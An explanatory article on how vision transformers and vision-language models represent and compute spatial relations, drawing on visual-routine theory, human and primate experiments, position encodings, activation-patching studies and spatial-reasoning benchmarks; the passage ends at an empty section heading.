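# How Vision Models Compute Spatial Relations: Finding and Testing the Steps Inside

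## Spatial relations, vision models and what an explanation requires

A spatial relation is how two or more things are positioned relative to one another, such as left of, above, inside, on, between or nearer than. People report these relations effortlessly, and computer vision models can report them too, but less reliably. Given a photograph of a laid table and the question "Is the cup left of the plate?", a current model answers yes or no. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, want to know how the model computes that answer from the photograph.

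Any solver, human or artificial, has to find the cup and the plate, distinguish them, get a position for each, compare the positions in some frame of reference, and choose a word. The psychologists Logan and Sadler divided the task similarly in the 1990s. In their account, as summarised in *Computer mouse tracking reveals motor signatures in a cognitive task* (Lins and Schöner, 2019), a person first links each name in the phrase to a location ("spatial indexing"), then centres a reference frame on the plate, lays over it a template that scores every location on how well it fits "left of", and then reads off the score at the cup. In the simplest case, the template reduces to a subtraction. If x is horizontal position in the image, the cup is left of the plate when x(cup) − x(plate) is negative.

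Order matters in a spatial relation, as it does in the subtraction. "A is above B" and "B is above A" are different claims, so one object must be the target (the thing the sentence locates) and the other the reference. Roth and Franconeri (2012), in *Asymmetric Coding of Categorical Spatial Relations in Both Language and Vision*, use the example of a red ball and a green ball. A solver may register that both balls are present, and even that the pair lies horizontally, since a blurred version of the scene contains a horizontal stripe, but this information doesn't determine which ball is on the left.

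"Left" has no meaning without a frame of reference. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, give the example of a ball near a car, with a woman standing nearby. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, left of the car from the woman's, and right of the car from the car's own. English speakers who don't state the frame usually mean the viewer's. Even the viewer's frame varies between languages when the reference object has no front. English reverses only front and back, while Tamil rotates the whole frame 180 degrees, which also reverses left and right. Lee and colleagues count an object as being in the named direction if it lies anywhere within the half-circle centred on that direction.

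These requirements describe the task, and a network need not have a separate component for each one. Some solvers score well without meeting every requirement.

### Kinds of relation

The relations that researchers test differ in what information settles them, so a mechanism that serves one may be useless for another.

| Relation | Example | What settles it | Still true if the objects trade places in the sentence? |
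|---|---|---|---|
| Projective | The cup is left of the plate | Order of two positions along an axis of the frame | No |
| Containment | The spoon is in the cup | Whether one object's boundary encloses the other | No |
| Support | The cup is on the table | Contact, and which object bears the weight | No |
| Distance | The cup is near the plate | Separation between the two | Yes |
| Depth | The cup is nearer the camera than the plate | Each object's distance from the viewer | No |
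| Same-different | The cup is the same colour as the plate | Features of the objects; position plays no part | Yes |

Projective relations are the easiest to reduce to numbers. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines them as the relations one can quantify from the coordinates of the two objects. Containment depends on the shape and extent of the container, which those coordinates don't capture. Support depends on physics that a still image shows only indirectly. The types are also hard to separate cleanly in practice. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that watch video, classifies a mug on a table as containment, even though it has a separate support category for questions about what holds an object up.

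The distance between objects is easy to confuse with their depth. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) has models rank pairs of objects by the three-dimensional distance between their centres, and distinguishes this from depth order, which is measured along the camera's line of sight. Two cups can be a metre apart at the same depth. A photograph has no third dimension, so a model has to infer depth from cues. For example, things higher in the picture tend to be farther away, but this cue is misleading in scenes where they aren't.

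Same-different is not a spatial relation, because moving the objects around does not change the answer. Inventories of relations still include it. For example, *RelationVGGT* (2026), which concerns relations in 3D scenes, lists "same colour as" alongside "inside", "on" and "above". Researchers study it with the spatial relations because it isolates the comparison. A solver must still find two objects, keep them distinct and compare them, but it needs no frame of reference and no target or reference role. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, add that the judgement underlies everyday questions such as how many plates are on a table, that bees, ducklings and crows can make it, and that it has proved surprisingly hard for artificial networks. A same-different experiment cannot show how a network handles position or direction.

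### How the networks process an image

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network, the standard design before 2020, slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is a patch of weights, perhaps three pixels by three. At every location, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values they cover and adds up the products. The output is a new grid that marks where the filter's pattern occurs, and the next layer applies its own filters to that grid. Because the same weights apply everywhere, moving a cup within the image moves the response to the cup without otherwise changing it.

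Contrary to that logic, a filter's response does carry information about where in the image the filter sits. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) froze trained convolutional networks and fitted a small readout to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the internal features alone. With features from ResNet-152, the predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.93 on photographs and 0.99 on plain black images; without a trained network, the readout scored about zero. The position information came from zero padding, the border of zeros that designers add around an image so that filters can run at its edges. The border gives the network a reference point, and later layers carry the information inwards.

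The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), instead cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of numbers and uses one learned matrix to convert the list into a vector, the patch's token. It then processes the tokens through a stack of layers (12 in the "Base" size), as a language model does with words.

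Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. In the attention part, each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The head compares one token's query with every token's key, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and gives that token the weighted sum of the values. This is how information about the plate can reach the patch that shows the cup. The heads within a layer run in parallel. The MLP, a small network, then transforms each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts pass information through a residual stream, the running vector kept for each token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so what an early layer writes stays available until a later layer removes it. The paper is about language transformers, but a ViT is built the same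 way.

Attention by itself does not depend on where patches are in the image. Shuffling the patches does not change what each token receives, so a transformer without position information could not distinguish a cup to the left of a plate from a plate to the left of a cup. Designers therefore add a position code, and two kinds are common.

A learned absolute code is a table with one vector per grid cell. The network adds the vector for cell n to the patch token once, before the first layer, and training sets the values. The table does not initially encode that cell 15 lies directly below cell 1, so the network has to learn the two-dimensional layout.

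A rotary code rotates the query and key vectors inside every attention layer by angles proportional to position, and adds nothing to the token itself. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024) set out the algebra in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*. If q is the query of the token at position n and k the key of the token at position m, both written as complex numbers, the rotated match score is the real part of q · k* · e^(i(n−m)θ), where k* is the complex conjugate of k and θ a fixed frequency. Position therefore affects the score only through the offset n − m. For images, a common version uses half of the rotations for the column and half for the row. A cup in column 3 and a plate in column 10 then get the same match score as they would in columns 1 and 8, other things being equal. That looks convenient for computing "left of", which also depends on offset.

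The choice between absolute and rotary position codes changes where a vision transformer represents position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compared four ViTs with absolute codes and four with rotary codes. With absolute codes, position was in the residual stream from the start, mostly in about 20 features that each covered a band of rows or columns. With rotary codes, it built up over the first few layers. Rotary codes supply only the offsets between patches, which cannot determine absolute position on their own, and these networks used the edge of the image as a reference point, much as the padded convolutional networks do. At the fifth layer, a readout identified a patch's row or column with 95–100% accuracy at the border but only 14–56% in the interior.

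A vision-language model (VLM) joins a ViT, which serves as the encoder, to a language model. A connector, usually a small MLP, converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model expects. The language model reads these visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the question. In LLaVA-1.5, an early and simple design, the encoder is essentially what *Counting Circuits* (2026) calls a "visual tokenizer". Newer designs have more connections between the parts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token, and further connectors that carry features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

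Information about position can therefore enter a vision-language model by more than one route. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, list three: the content of the patches, which can itself show orientation; the encoder's position code; and the positions and order of the visual tokens in the language model, which has its own position code.

### What counts as a step

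A computation decomposes if it contains steps. A step has an input, an output and a causal role that an experimenter can change separately. For example, a model might have a step that compares the cup's position with the plate's. Its input would be the two positions and their roles, and its output would be a side. If this step exists, replacing the cup's position with one on the other side of the plate should change "left" to "right", and the model should still treat the cup as a cup.

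Lepori and colleagues stated such a hypothesis for the same-different task before looking for it in the network. In their hypothesis, the model extracts the shape and colour of each object, compares the shapes and the colours, and returns "same" if both match and "different" otherwise. Each step involves a quantity that should exist somewhere in the network, and overwriting that quantity should change the answer in a predictable way. This prediction distinguishes a step in the computation from a mere correlate. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, may accurately read the cup's colour from a vector that the rest of the network does not use.

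"On its own" is a matter of degree. When Mannes and colleagues switched off only the row rotations in their rotary networks, the readout for rows fell to chance while the readout for columns stayed within seven points of its normal accuracy, so row and column are nearly but not perfectly separable there. In the absolute-code networks, deleting the row features left part of the row information readable, so those features held much but not all of the row code. A step may also be spread over many heads or several layers, because the definition requires a separable role but not a single location.

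### Serial and parallel

Two steps are serial if the second needs the output of the first, and parallel if neither needs the other's output. Networks can be serial in two ways.

Steps are serial in depth when successive layers carry them out within one pass through the network. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the one on a given side of another. They then used activation patching, replacing the internal vector at the last word of the prompt with the vector from a run on a different image, one layer at a time. Replacing it at any layer up to 19 had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour of the original image's square at the position that was correct for the other image. From layer 23, it gave the colour that was correct for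 the other image. So the model selected the position first and retrieved the colour in later layers.

Steps are serial in time when the system runs repeatedly and later runs use what earlier ones produced. Lins and Schöner describe a neural model of human performance that works this way. Given "the green item to the left of the red one", the model searches for red, selects one red item and stores its position. Only then does it search for green and score the green items against a template centred on the stored position. If nothing fits, it tries another red item. Shimon Ullman's theory of visual routines also describes serial steps, explaining human spatial judgement by sequences of basic operations. A VLM would do something comparable if it wrote out the cup's coordinates, then the plate's, and then compared them, because each word it writes takes a fresh pass through the language model.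 This matters in practice because a 12-layer encoder allows at most 12 rounds of attention per pass, however cluttered the table, whereas repeated passes can continue for as long as necessary.

Row and column in the rotary networks are a small example of parallel processing, since each set of rotations works whether or not the other is running. Parallel steps can also happen at different depths. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that the encoder supplies the order of objects and that the language model forms its own ordering several layers later. This later ordering does not depend on the encoder's and can partly make up for it when the experimenters remove it.

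### Why answers alone cannot decide

Lepori and colleagues note that very different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one algorithm compares the horizontal positions of a cup and a plate, while another ignores the plate and outputs "left" whenever the cup is in the left half of the picture. They agree on most photographs where the cup and plate are on opposite sides of the middle. An experimenter can tell them apart by putting both objects in the same half. Roth and Franconeri took a similar precaution with their human subjects, varying the positions so that the location of the first dot did not reveal the relation.

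Errors are also informative, up to a point. Cui, Yang and colleagues took questions that three VLMs got wrong and swapped the two objects in the wording, which should reverse the answer. In 64–93% of cases, depending on the model and the axis, the answer stayed the same. There are at least three possible explanations. The model may not attach the relation to the right object, it may not have located the objects, or it may be answering from the target's position in the image and ignoring the reference object. Some of the errors simply reflect a bias toward one word, which also appears when the image is blank.

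Better test images would narrow this down only so far. One network could store a column number for each object and subtract, while another could store no column numbers and read the sign of the offset directly through rotary attention. If both were right on every possible photograph, no set of photographs could distinguish them. Editing the networks' internal states could, because overwriting the cup's stored column would change only the first network's answer.

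## Visual routines and the predictions they make for a network

Before overwriting a step inside a network, an experimenter needs a guess about what the steps are. The best-developed guesses come from a theory of human vision. In *Visual Routines*, Ullman (1983; journal version 1984) proposed that people perceive spatial relations by running sequences of basic operations over an internal image, and that a small, fixed set of operations, in different sequences, serves every relation. Ullman (1996) restated the theory in *Visual Cognition and Visual Routines*, with a decade of further experiments.

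### Base representations, routines and operations

Ullman divides this kind of seeing into two stages. Early vision builds the base representations, which are maps of edges, colour, motion and depth across the visual field. These maps depend only on the image, and much the same processing runs everywhere at once. Routines then work on the maps. They depend on the viewer's question, apply only at selected places, and store their results in incremental representations that later routines can use. For example, once one routine has separated a cup from the clutter around it, another can examine only that region.

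Choosing a suitable routine requires some knowledge of the scene, which the viewer may not have yet. Ullman proposed universal routines in 1984 to solve this problem. *Cognitive programs* (Tsotsos and Kruijne, 2014) summarises them as routines that need no prior knowledge, can run on any scene, and supply a first analysis for more specific routines to build on.

He suggested five elemental operations, chosen mainly because they would be useful, and did not regard the list as complete.

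| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the processing focus | Moves the place where the next operation applies, with or without an eye movement | Going from the cup to the plate |
| Indexing | Picks out a place that differs from its surroundings in a simple feature, so that the focus can jump there | Finding the one red cup among white ones |
| Bounded activation, or colouring | Spreads activity from a starting point until it meets a boundary | Filling the area within the plate's rim |
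| Boundary tracing | Follows a contour | Following a lamp's cord to its socket |
| Marking | Records a place for later reference | Counting cups without counting one twice |

Ullman gives three reasons to expect such a system. One is that relations are abstract. "Inside" applies to an unlimited number of pictures that need not resemble one another, so no memory could store them all as templates. Some tasks only appear to be abstract. Octopuses that had learned to tell squares from diamonds then treated triangles as diamonds. They had apparently learned to check for a pointed top, which requires looking at only one small region.

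People can also answer new questions, such as whether the green and red items lie on the same side of a vertical line, so they must be able to assemble new procedures from existing parts. The last reason is that the brain has room for an edge detector at every point in the visual field, but hardly for a complete inside/outside module at every point. Routines therefore have to share machinery and take turns using it.

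The economy argument applies poorly to a vision transformer. A ViT uses the same weights for every patch, so it can run an operation at all 196 positions in one layer without extra parameters. But Ullman gives another argument for working in sequence that holds for any system. Colouring that starts everywhere at once fills the whole picture and distinguishes nothing, so the system has to choose a starting point first.

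### Inside or outside, step by step

Ullman's main example is deciding whether a cross lies inside a closed curve. In the grid below, # marks a U-shaped closed curve and the dots are empty cells outside it. The cross is in the cell labelled 0. Each other number is the round in which colouring reaches that cell.

```
. # # # . # # # .
. # 0 # . # 8 # .
. # 1 # # # 7 # .
. # 2 3 4 5 6 # .
. # # # # # # # .
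```

A routine for this picture could run as follows.

1. Indexing picks out the cross, because nothing else looks like it.
2. The focus shifts to the cross.
3. Colouring spreads from there. A cell turns on in round t + 1 if it contains no boundary and at least one of its four neighbours was on in round t.
4. After round 8 no further cell can turn on, so colouring stops.
5. The focus shifts to the edge of the grid, which lies outside the curve by definition. No cell there is on, so the cross is inside.

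If the cross were in the notch between the two arms, colouring would reach the top edge in one round and the answer would be "outside". Ullman describes a simple mechanism for the spread, in which one layer of units carries the activity and another holds the boundaries and stops the activity from crossing them.

Another procedure, which needs no colouring, draws a straight line from the cross to the edge and counts how often it meets the curve. An odd number means "inside". Going right from the cross, the line meets three walls, so the answer is correct. But the method fails easily. If the middle cell of the bottom wall is missing, the curve is open and has no inside. The line still meets three walls, so the method wrongly answers "inside", whereas colouring leaks through the gap in round 5. The method also fails when a second cross sits in the cell labelled 8 and the question is whether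 one curve encloses both crosses. The line between them meets two walls, just as it would if each arm were a separate closed box. Colouring answers the question by reaching the second cross. People handle such cases easily, and Ullman concludes that they don't count intersections.

Simple colouring does not fit human performance perfectly either. Colouring takes more rounds when the picture is enlarged, whereas people take almost the same time for large and small versions. Ullman proposes colouring at several resolutions at once, so that coarse units cross open areas quickly, but he doubts that even this would match human vision.

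The same operations can be combined into a different routine. This one starts with the focus outside the curve, moves it towards the curve, and marks the point where they meet. It then traces the curve clockwise, colouring the area on the right, and stops when it returns to the mark. If it reaches a loose end first, the curve is open. Which routine is quicker depends on the shape of the curve and the position of the cross, so the theory does not tie each relation to one procedure.

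Correct answers on easy pictures are weak evidence that a solver uses such a routine. Pigeons are good at classifying pictures, but Ullman reports that they can do the inside/outside task only with simple figures. They seem to rely on whether the nearby part of the contour is convex or concave.

### Evidence from people and monkeys

The strongest evidence from humans concerns tracing. In a 1986 experiment, Pierre Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay showed people two curves and two small crosses, and asked whether both crosses were on the same curve. One cross was where the person was looking. The other was always 1.8 degrees of visual angle away in a straight line, but the distance along the curve varied in steps of 2.2 degrees. The picture stayed up for only a quarter of a second, too briefly for anyone to follow the curve with their eyes.

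Answers took longer the farther apart the crosses were along the curve. Ullman puts the average tracing speed at about 40 degrees per second, so each 2.2-degree step would add roughly 55 milliseconds. Nobody noticed tracing the curve, and people reported that they had "simply seen" the answer, though even the fastest condition took about 750 milliseconds. Introspection is therefore a poor guide to whether a judgement has steps.

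Ullman describes the increase in tracing time with path length as roughly linear, while Romanycia (1987), in *The Design and Control of Visual Routines*, calls it roughly quadratic. Only a linear increase implies that tracing keeps a constant speed, but in both accounts longer paths take more time. Later experiments found that tracing slows down on tight bends and near other contours. The effect of path length almost disappeared when one curve was green and the other red, because people could compare the colours at the two crosses instead of tracing. An experimenter testing a network has to rule out the same kind of shortcut.

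Reaction times cannot show what happens along the curve during tracing. In *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?*, Crundall, Dewhurst and Underwood suggest that attention may travel along the line like a zoom lens, or it may spread to cover the part already traced.

Recordings from monkeys favour spreading. *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning* (Mollard, Wacongne and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work, much of it by Pieter Roelfsema's group. The monkeys kept their eyes on a central point while mentally following the curve attached to it and ignoring a second curve, then looked at the far end of the curve they had followed. At first, neurons in the primary visual cortex responded only to what was in their own small part of the image. Later in the response, neurons whose part of the image contained the target curve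 fired more strongly than those whose part contained the other curve. This increase appeared first near the start of the target curve and then farther along it.

Two further tasks combined tracing with search. In search-then-trace, the monkey had to find a marker of a given colour and then follow the curve that began there. Firing rose at the marker after 159 milliseconds and along the curve after 229. In trace-then-search, the monkey followed a curve to a coloured marker and then looked for a disc of the same colour. The enhancement appeared at the marker after 180 milliseconds and at the disc after 267. The same two operations ran in either order, and the second always used the result of the first. Mollard and colleagues identify the early response with Ullman's base representation and the later enhancement with his incremental representation.

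Like a probe, these recordings show that the enhanced firing accompanies the task, but not that the monkey's choice depends on it. Researchers can test for such dependence in artificial networks, including the recurrent networks trained to trace curves by Mollard and colleagues and by Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*.

The evidence for the other operations is uneven. For shifting, Ullman cites an experiment by Tsal in which a dot briefly marked the place where a letter was about to appear. People identified the letter faster the earlier the dot came, up to a point where extra lead time stopped helping. That point came about 8 milliseconds later for each degree from the centre of gaze, as expected if the focus of attention takes time to travel. For indexing, he relies on Anne Treisman's search experiments. People found a blue letter among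 as many as 30 brown and green ones in nearly constant time. When only the combination of colour and shape set the target apart, as with a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, each extra item slowed them down. Ullman supports colouring and marking mostly by arguing that they would be useful.

### Judging left and right

Judging that a cup is to the left of a plate doesn't require colouring or tracing, and it feels instantaneous. The judgement could be a single parallel step even if curve tracing is serial.

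Experiments by Steven Franconeri's group suggest otherwise, at least for people. In 2012 Franconeri and colleagues tracked people's attention through an electrical signal on the scalp while they judged how two objects were arranged. Attention shifted during the judgement, even though people felt they were taking in both objects at once. Roth and Franconeri instead controlled attention, by showing one of the two objects slightly before the full display. People were faster to confirm a sentence about the arrangement when the early object was its target, the object whose position the sentence describes. This held for left/right and above/below. Roth and Franconeri infer that the location of attention determines which object takes the target role. On that account, people would not need a separate label to keep "red left of green" apart from "green left of red".

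The remaining steps use the reference frame and the template from Logan and Sadler's account. The frame has an origin, an orientation and a direction. Changing the frame while keeping the template gives the answer from the woman's viewpoint instead of the camera's.

A template and a subtraction predict different behaviour. In Logan and Sadler's scheme, the template has good, acceptable and bad regions that shade into one another. If one cup is four units left of the plate and level with it, and another is one unit left and four units up, subtracting horizontal positions gives −4 and −1, so both cups count as left. But the second cup is 76 degrees off the leftward axis, which makes it a poor example of "left", and most people would say it was above the plate. A network that fits a template should become less confident that the cup is left as it moves round towards the top of the plate, while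 a network that only takes the sign of the difference should stay confident until the cup is almost directly above.

Logan also found that search for a relation is slow. People looking for a dash above a plus sign, among pairs with the plus on top, took longer with each additional pair, as they would if they had to check the pairs one at a time.

The visual system has to keep track of two objects before it can compare them. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that it does this with a small number of indexes, which he called FINSTs, short for "fingers of instantiation", because an index picks out a thing as a pointing finger does, without describing it. Romanycia explains that several indexes can be active at once, and that each stays attached to its item even when the item moves across the retina. A group of indexes can therefore represent how items are arranged wherever the image falls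 on the eye. Pylyshyn and Storm tested the idea by asking people to follow a few moving crosses among others that looked the same, so that describing each cross would not have helped. People could keep track of about four or five.

Ullman's mark records a place, while Pylyshyn's index follows an object. If the cup slides across the table, the mark stays where the cup was and the index moves with the cup. The two are hard to tell apart in a single still image, so a test on a network has to compare images in which the objects have changed places.

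### Routines as programs

A routine is a sequence of named operations, so it is easy to write as a computer program. Romanycia's 1987 system handled requests such as "Find all the squares inside triangles" for drawings of simple shapes. It computed eleven properties and relations, including closed, convex, inside, touching and parallel, from a shared set of operations. In the early 1990s, David Chapman built a program that played a video game by applying routines to the contents of the screen, though it received those contents directly instead of extracting them from an image. *Spatial Routines for Sketches* (2019) extends the idea to symbolic descriptions, using operations that turn a drawing into a description, compare two descriptions, and apply the differences to solve a problem.

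Neural versions appeared in the mid-2010s. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks, which break a question into parts and connect small trained networks, one for each part. In 2017 Justin Johnson and colleagues published CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions about them and the program that answers each question. The program below handles "Is the cup left of the plate?" in the same style. The right-hand column shows each line's output for a scene in which a cup and a spoon are on a table, to the left of a plate.

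```
1  scene            cup, plate, spoon
2  filter[plate]    plate
3  unique           plate
4  relate[left]     cup, spoon
5  filter[cup]      cup
6  exist            yes
```

The program uses the filter operation twice, with different arguments. Line 4 cannot run before line 3, because line 3 supplies the object it starts from. Replacing the output of line 3 with the spoon would leave the rest of the program unchanged, and the program would then compute whether the cup is left of the spoon.

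By 2018, the best program-based systems answered almost every CLEVR question correctly. But their designers had built in the steps, so their success doesn't show that a network trained only on images and answers would develop similar ones. A high score also doesn't require a program structure. FiLM, a network by Ethan Perez and colleagues, reached about 98% on the same benchmark without modules or an explicit program. *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (Vaishnav, 2023) presents an intermediate design. It has no written program, but it generates its own queries, uses them to shift attention, and stores what it finds in memory.

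### Later revisions

Tsotsos and Kruijne revised Ullman's theory in 2014 under the name Cognitive Programs. They argue that one forward sweep through the visual system does not produce a complete base representation for routines to work on. Attention changes how early neurons respond, sometimes before the image appears, so the two stages are less separate than Ullman supposed. In their version, memory holds general "methods", such as how to search for something. A method adapted to the current task becomes a "script" that the visual system can execute.

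Their elemental operations are also smaller: reading from memory and writing to it, making yes-or-no decisions, and setting control signals. Tracing becomes a program made up of these operations. This complicates the search for operations inside a network, because even if no single component traces boundaries, the network may still trace them by combining smaller steps that it also uses elsewhere.

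People also vary their programs. *Active Observer Visual Problem-Solving Methods are Dynamically Hypothesized, Deployed and Tested* (Solbach and Tsotsos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 47 people walked around pairs of unfamiliar block objects and decided whether the two were the same. They were right in about 94% of 846 trials, but they needed 92 fixations on average and never fewer than six. Solbach and Tsotsos conclude that people try a sequence of actions and switch to another if it fails. Much of this looking was needed because solid objects hide parts of themselves, so we can infer little from these numbers about how people judge a cup and a plate in a photograph. The results are still evidence against the idea that people have one stored routine for each judgement.

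### What a network should show

The alternative to a routine is a dedicated mechanism. For counting, Ullman discusses a possible network that responds only when exactly three items are in view, without shifting or marking. Such a network gives the right answer, but its computation does not divide into separate operations, and no part of it helps answer other questions. A vision model could likewise have learned "left of" as a single dedicated mapping from images to answers.

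Two of the predictions need care when applied to a network. A "fixed order" can only mean that some steps need the results of others. A viewer looking for a red vertical bar can check the red items for orientation or the vertical items for colour, and Ullman expects the choice to depend on which group is smaller. Similarly, a network may locate the cup and the plate in either order, or both at once, but it has to locate them before it can compare their positions.

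A feedforward network spends the same time on every image, so extra steps would not show up as a longer reaction time. A longer routine would instead need more layers, recurrent updates or output tokens.

| Prediction | Supporting result in a trained network | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Content-independent pointers | One vector picks out an object by place or order, and works the same for a cup or a plate | The vector works only for the kind of object it came from |
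| Reusable operations | Disabling one component impairs several relations that need the same operation | Each relation depends on its own separate components |
| A fixed order where one step needs another | Object positions become usable before the relation does, and disrupting them prevents the comparison | The relation forms normally while the object positions are missing |
| Cost that grows with the number of steps | Longer paths or chains of relations need more layers, updates or tokens | Depth and accuracy stay the same however long the chain |
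| Intermediate results that can be edited | Overwriting one object's position changes the answer as the comparison predicts and leaves its identity intact | The edit has no effect, or disrupts the answer unpredictably |

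## Choosing the relation, the images and the controls

The search begins with a task on which the model demonstrably uses the image, because a model that answers "left of" questions correctly by guessing has no comparison step for an experimenter to overwrite. The model also has to answer reliably, because an experimenter can't tell what an edit did to an answer that was already unstable. The task also needs a counterfactual image that reverses the relation and changes as little else as possible.

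Left and right are the easiest relations to reverse. Mirroring a photograph of a fork and a plate changes the correct answer, and the result still looks like an ordinary photograph. Reversing "above" by flipping the photograph vertically turns the table upside down. Flipping cannot reverse "in front of", because every object stays the same distance from the camera. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the limits of its work on depth. An experimenter can instead render the scene again with the objects at different depths. However, a mechanism found for left and right may not apply to containment or support.

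### Drawn, composited and natural images

Drawn images give the most control. In a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, a 32-by-32-pixel shape aligned with the patch grid fills four patches. If the experimenter moves it by a whole number of patches over a plain background, the two images contain the same patches in different places, and the experimenter knows which tokens belong to which object. A shift of five pixels would change the contents of the patches, because the shape's edges would no longer line up with the grid. But drawn images look little like the photographs the model was trained on, so the model may use a method on them that it doesn't use on a photograph of a cluttered table.

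Composited photographs, in which the experimenter pastes cut-outs of real objects onto a background, keep realistic textures and allow free placement, but lose natural lighting and contact. Wen, Jayaraman and Gao (2024) point out in *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations Between Objects?* that shadows can carry information about depth and contact. Composites therefore suit "left of" better than "on" or "behind".

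Natural photographs show whether a mechanism operates on the images people actually use, so a mechanism found in drawn images needs a second test on photographs. In photographs, though, objects straddle patch borders, and their identities partly predict their arrangement. Mirroring a photograph is the easiest way to make a counterfactual, but it also reverses details such as a cup's handle and any writing on it.

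### Three benchmarks

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, introduced two of the image sets that later studies use most. For What'sUp, they put a camera on a tripod and photographed household objects in sets of four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. In about half of the sets, the objects stand on a black tabletop, and "in front of" and "behind" replace "on" and "under". COCO-spatial uses everyday photographs from the COCO collection, but only those in which each named object appears once and covers at least 3% of the picture. Some of its captions give only one object's position in the image ("on the left"), so they can't be used to study how a model compares the positions of two objects.

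*Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduces CV-Bench, which turns the annotations of existing photo collections into questions and marks objects with coloured boxes where a name would be ambiguous.

| | What'sUp | COCO-spatial | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 820 photographs in 205 sets | 2,687 images | 2,638 questions: 650 on left/right or above/below, 788 on counting, 600 on depth order, 600 on relative distance |
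| Answer options | Four captions that differ in the preposition | Two opposite captions | Two for left/right and above/below |
| Chance | 25% | 50% | 50% for left/right and above/below |

The sets in What'sUp allow stricter scoring, in which a model must answer correctly for every photograph in a pair or set. A model that always answers "left" is correct on one photograph in each set, or 25%, but never on both photographs in a left/right pair. Random guessing gets both photographs in a pair correct one time in 16, and a whole set one time in 256.

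In 2023 these tests were hard for models. The best of the 18 models Kamath and colleagues tested scored 47.8% on What'sUp and 71.0% on COCO-spatial, and many were close to chance. People scored about 100% and 97%. By 2026 the small open models whose internals researchers study had become much better. Liao and colleagues measured 99–100% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on What'sUp's left/right photographs, using a version with two options instead of four. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-8B each answered 93.2% of CV-Bench's left/right questions correctly, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 90.1% and two smaller models scored 72–73%.

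Published scores for larger models usually cover all of CV-Bench. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) lists 89.6% for Gemini-3-Flash, 89.2% for Kimi-K2.5 and 84.2% for GPT-5.1. These totals are a poor guide to left/right accuracy. According to *MoLE* (2026), the total averages a 2D half and a 3D half, and more than half of the 2D questions are about counting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a total of 75.3%, fifteen points below its left/right score. An experimenter should therefore choose a model by its score on the relation under study.

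### What older networks found hard

Before vision-language models, researchers often used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which François Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. In each of its 23 problems, the solver sees drawings of closed shapes and has to learn from examples how to sort them into two categories. Most people work out the rule within twenty examples.

In 2018 Kim, Ricci and Serre trained shallow convolutional networks on these problems and found that the networks learned spatial problems much more easily than same-different problems. When the researchers separated the objects into different input channels, the same-different problems became as easy as the spatial ones, which suggests that the difficulty lay in keeping the objects separate.

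Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) refined the divide in *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*. They trained residual networks (a deeper kind of convolutional network) with 18, 50 and 152 layers on each problem, using between 500 and 120,000 examples, and grouped the problems by the networks' accuracy.

| Group | Problems | How hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simple spatial | Shapes touching (3, 11), close together (2), one inside another (4), arranged symmetrically (8, 10, 18) | 500 examples were enough for the 50-layer network |
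| Compound spatial | A large shape between two small ones (9), two small shapes equally far from a large one (12), small shapes on the same or opposite sides of a large one's outline (23) | With 500 examples, only the 152-layer network did well |
| Same-different | Two identical shapes, alone or combined with a further rule such as equal distances (6, 17) | Harder again |
| Same-different with a transformation | One shape a rotated and rescaled copy of the other (21) | The 50-layer network needed 120,000 examples |

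Problem 15 requires judging whether four shapes are identical, but it unexpectedly clustered with the compound spatial problems. Vaishnav and colleagues suspect that networks judge the outline of the group instead of comparing the shapes, because identical shapes form a square in these drawings and different ones form a trapezoid.

The ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Adding spatial attention to the 50-layer network improved its accuracy on every problem, and by 2024 Lepori and colleagues could study pretrained vision transformers that perform the same-different task in two stages. A network can learn all the simple spatial problems without telling left from right, because touching, nearness, containment and symmetry stay the same in a mirror image. The ease of those problems therefore doesn't imply that "left of" would be easy.

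### Right answers without the relation

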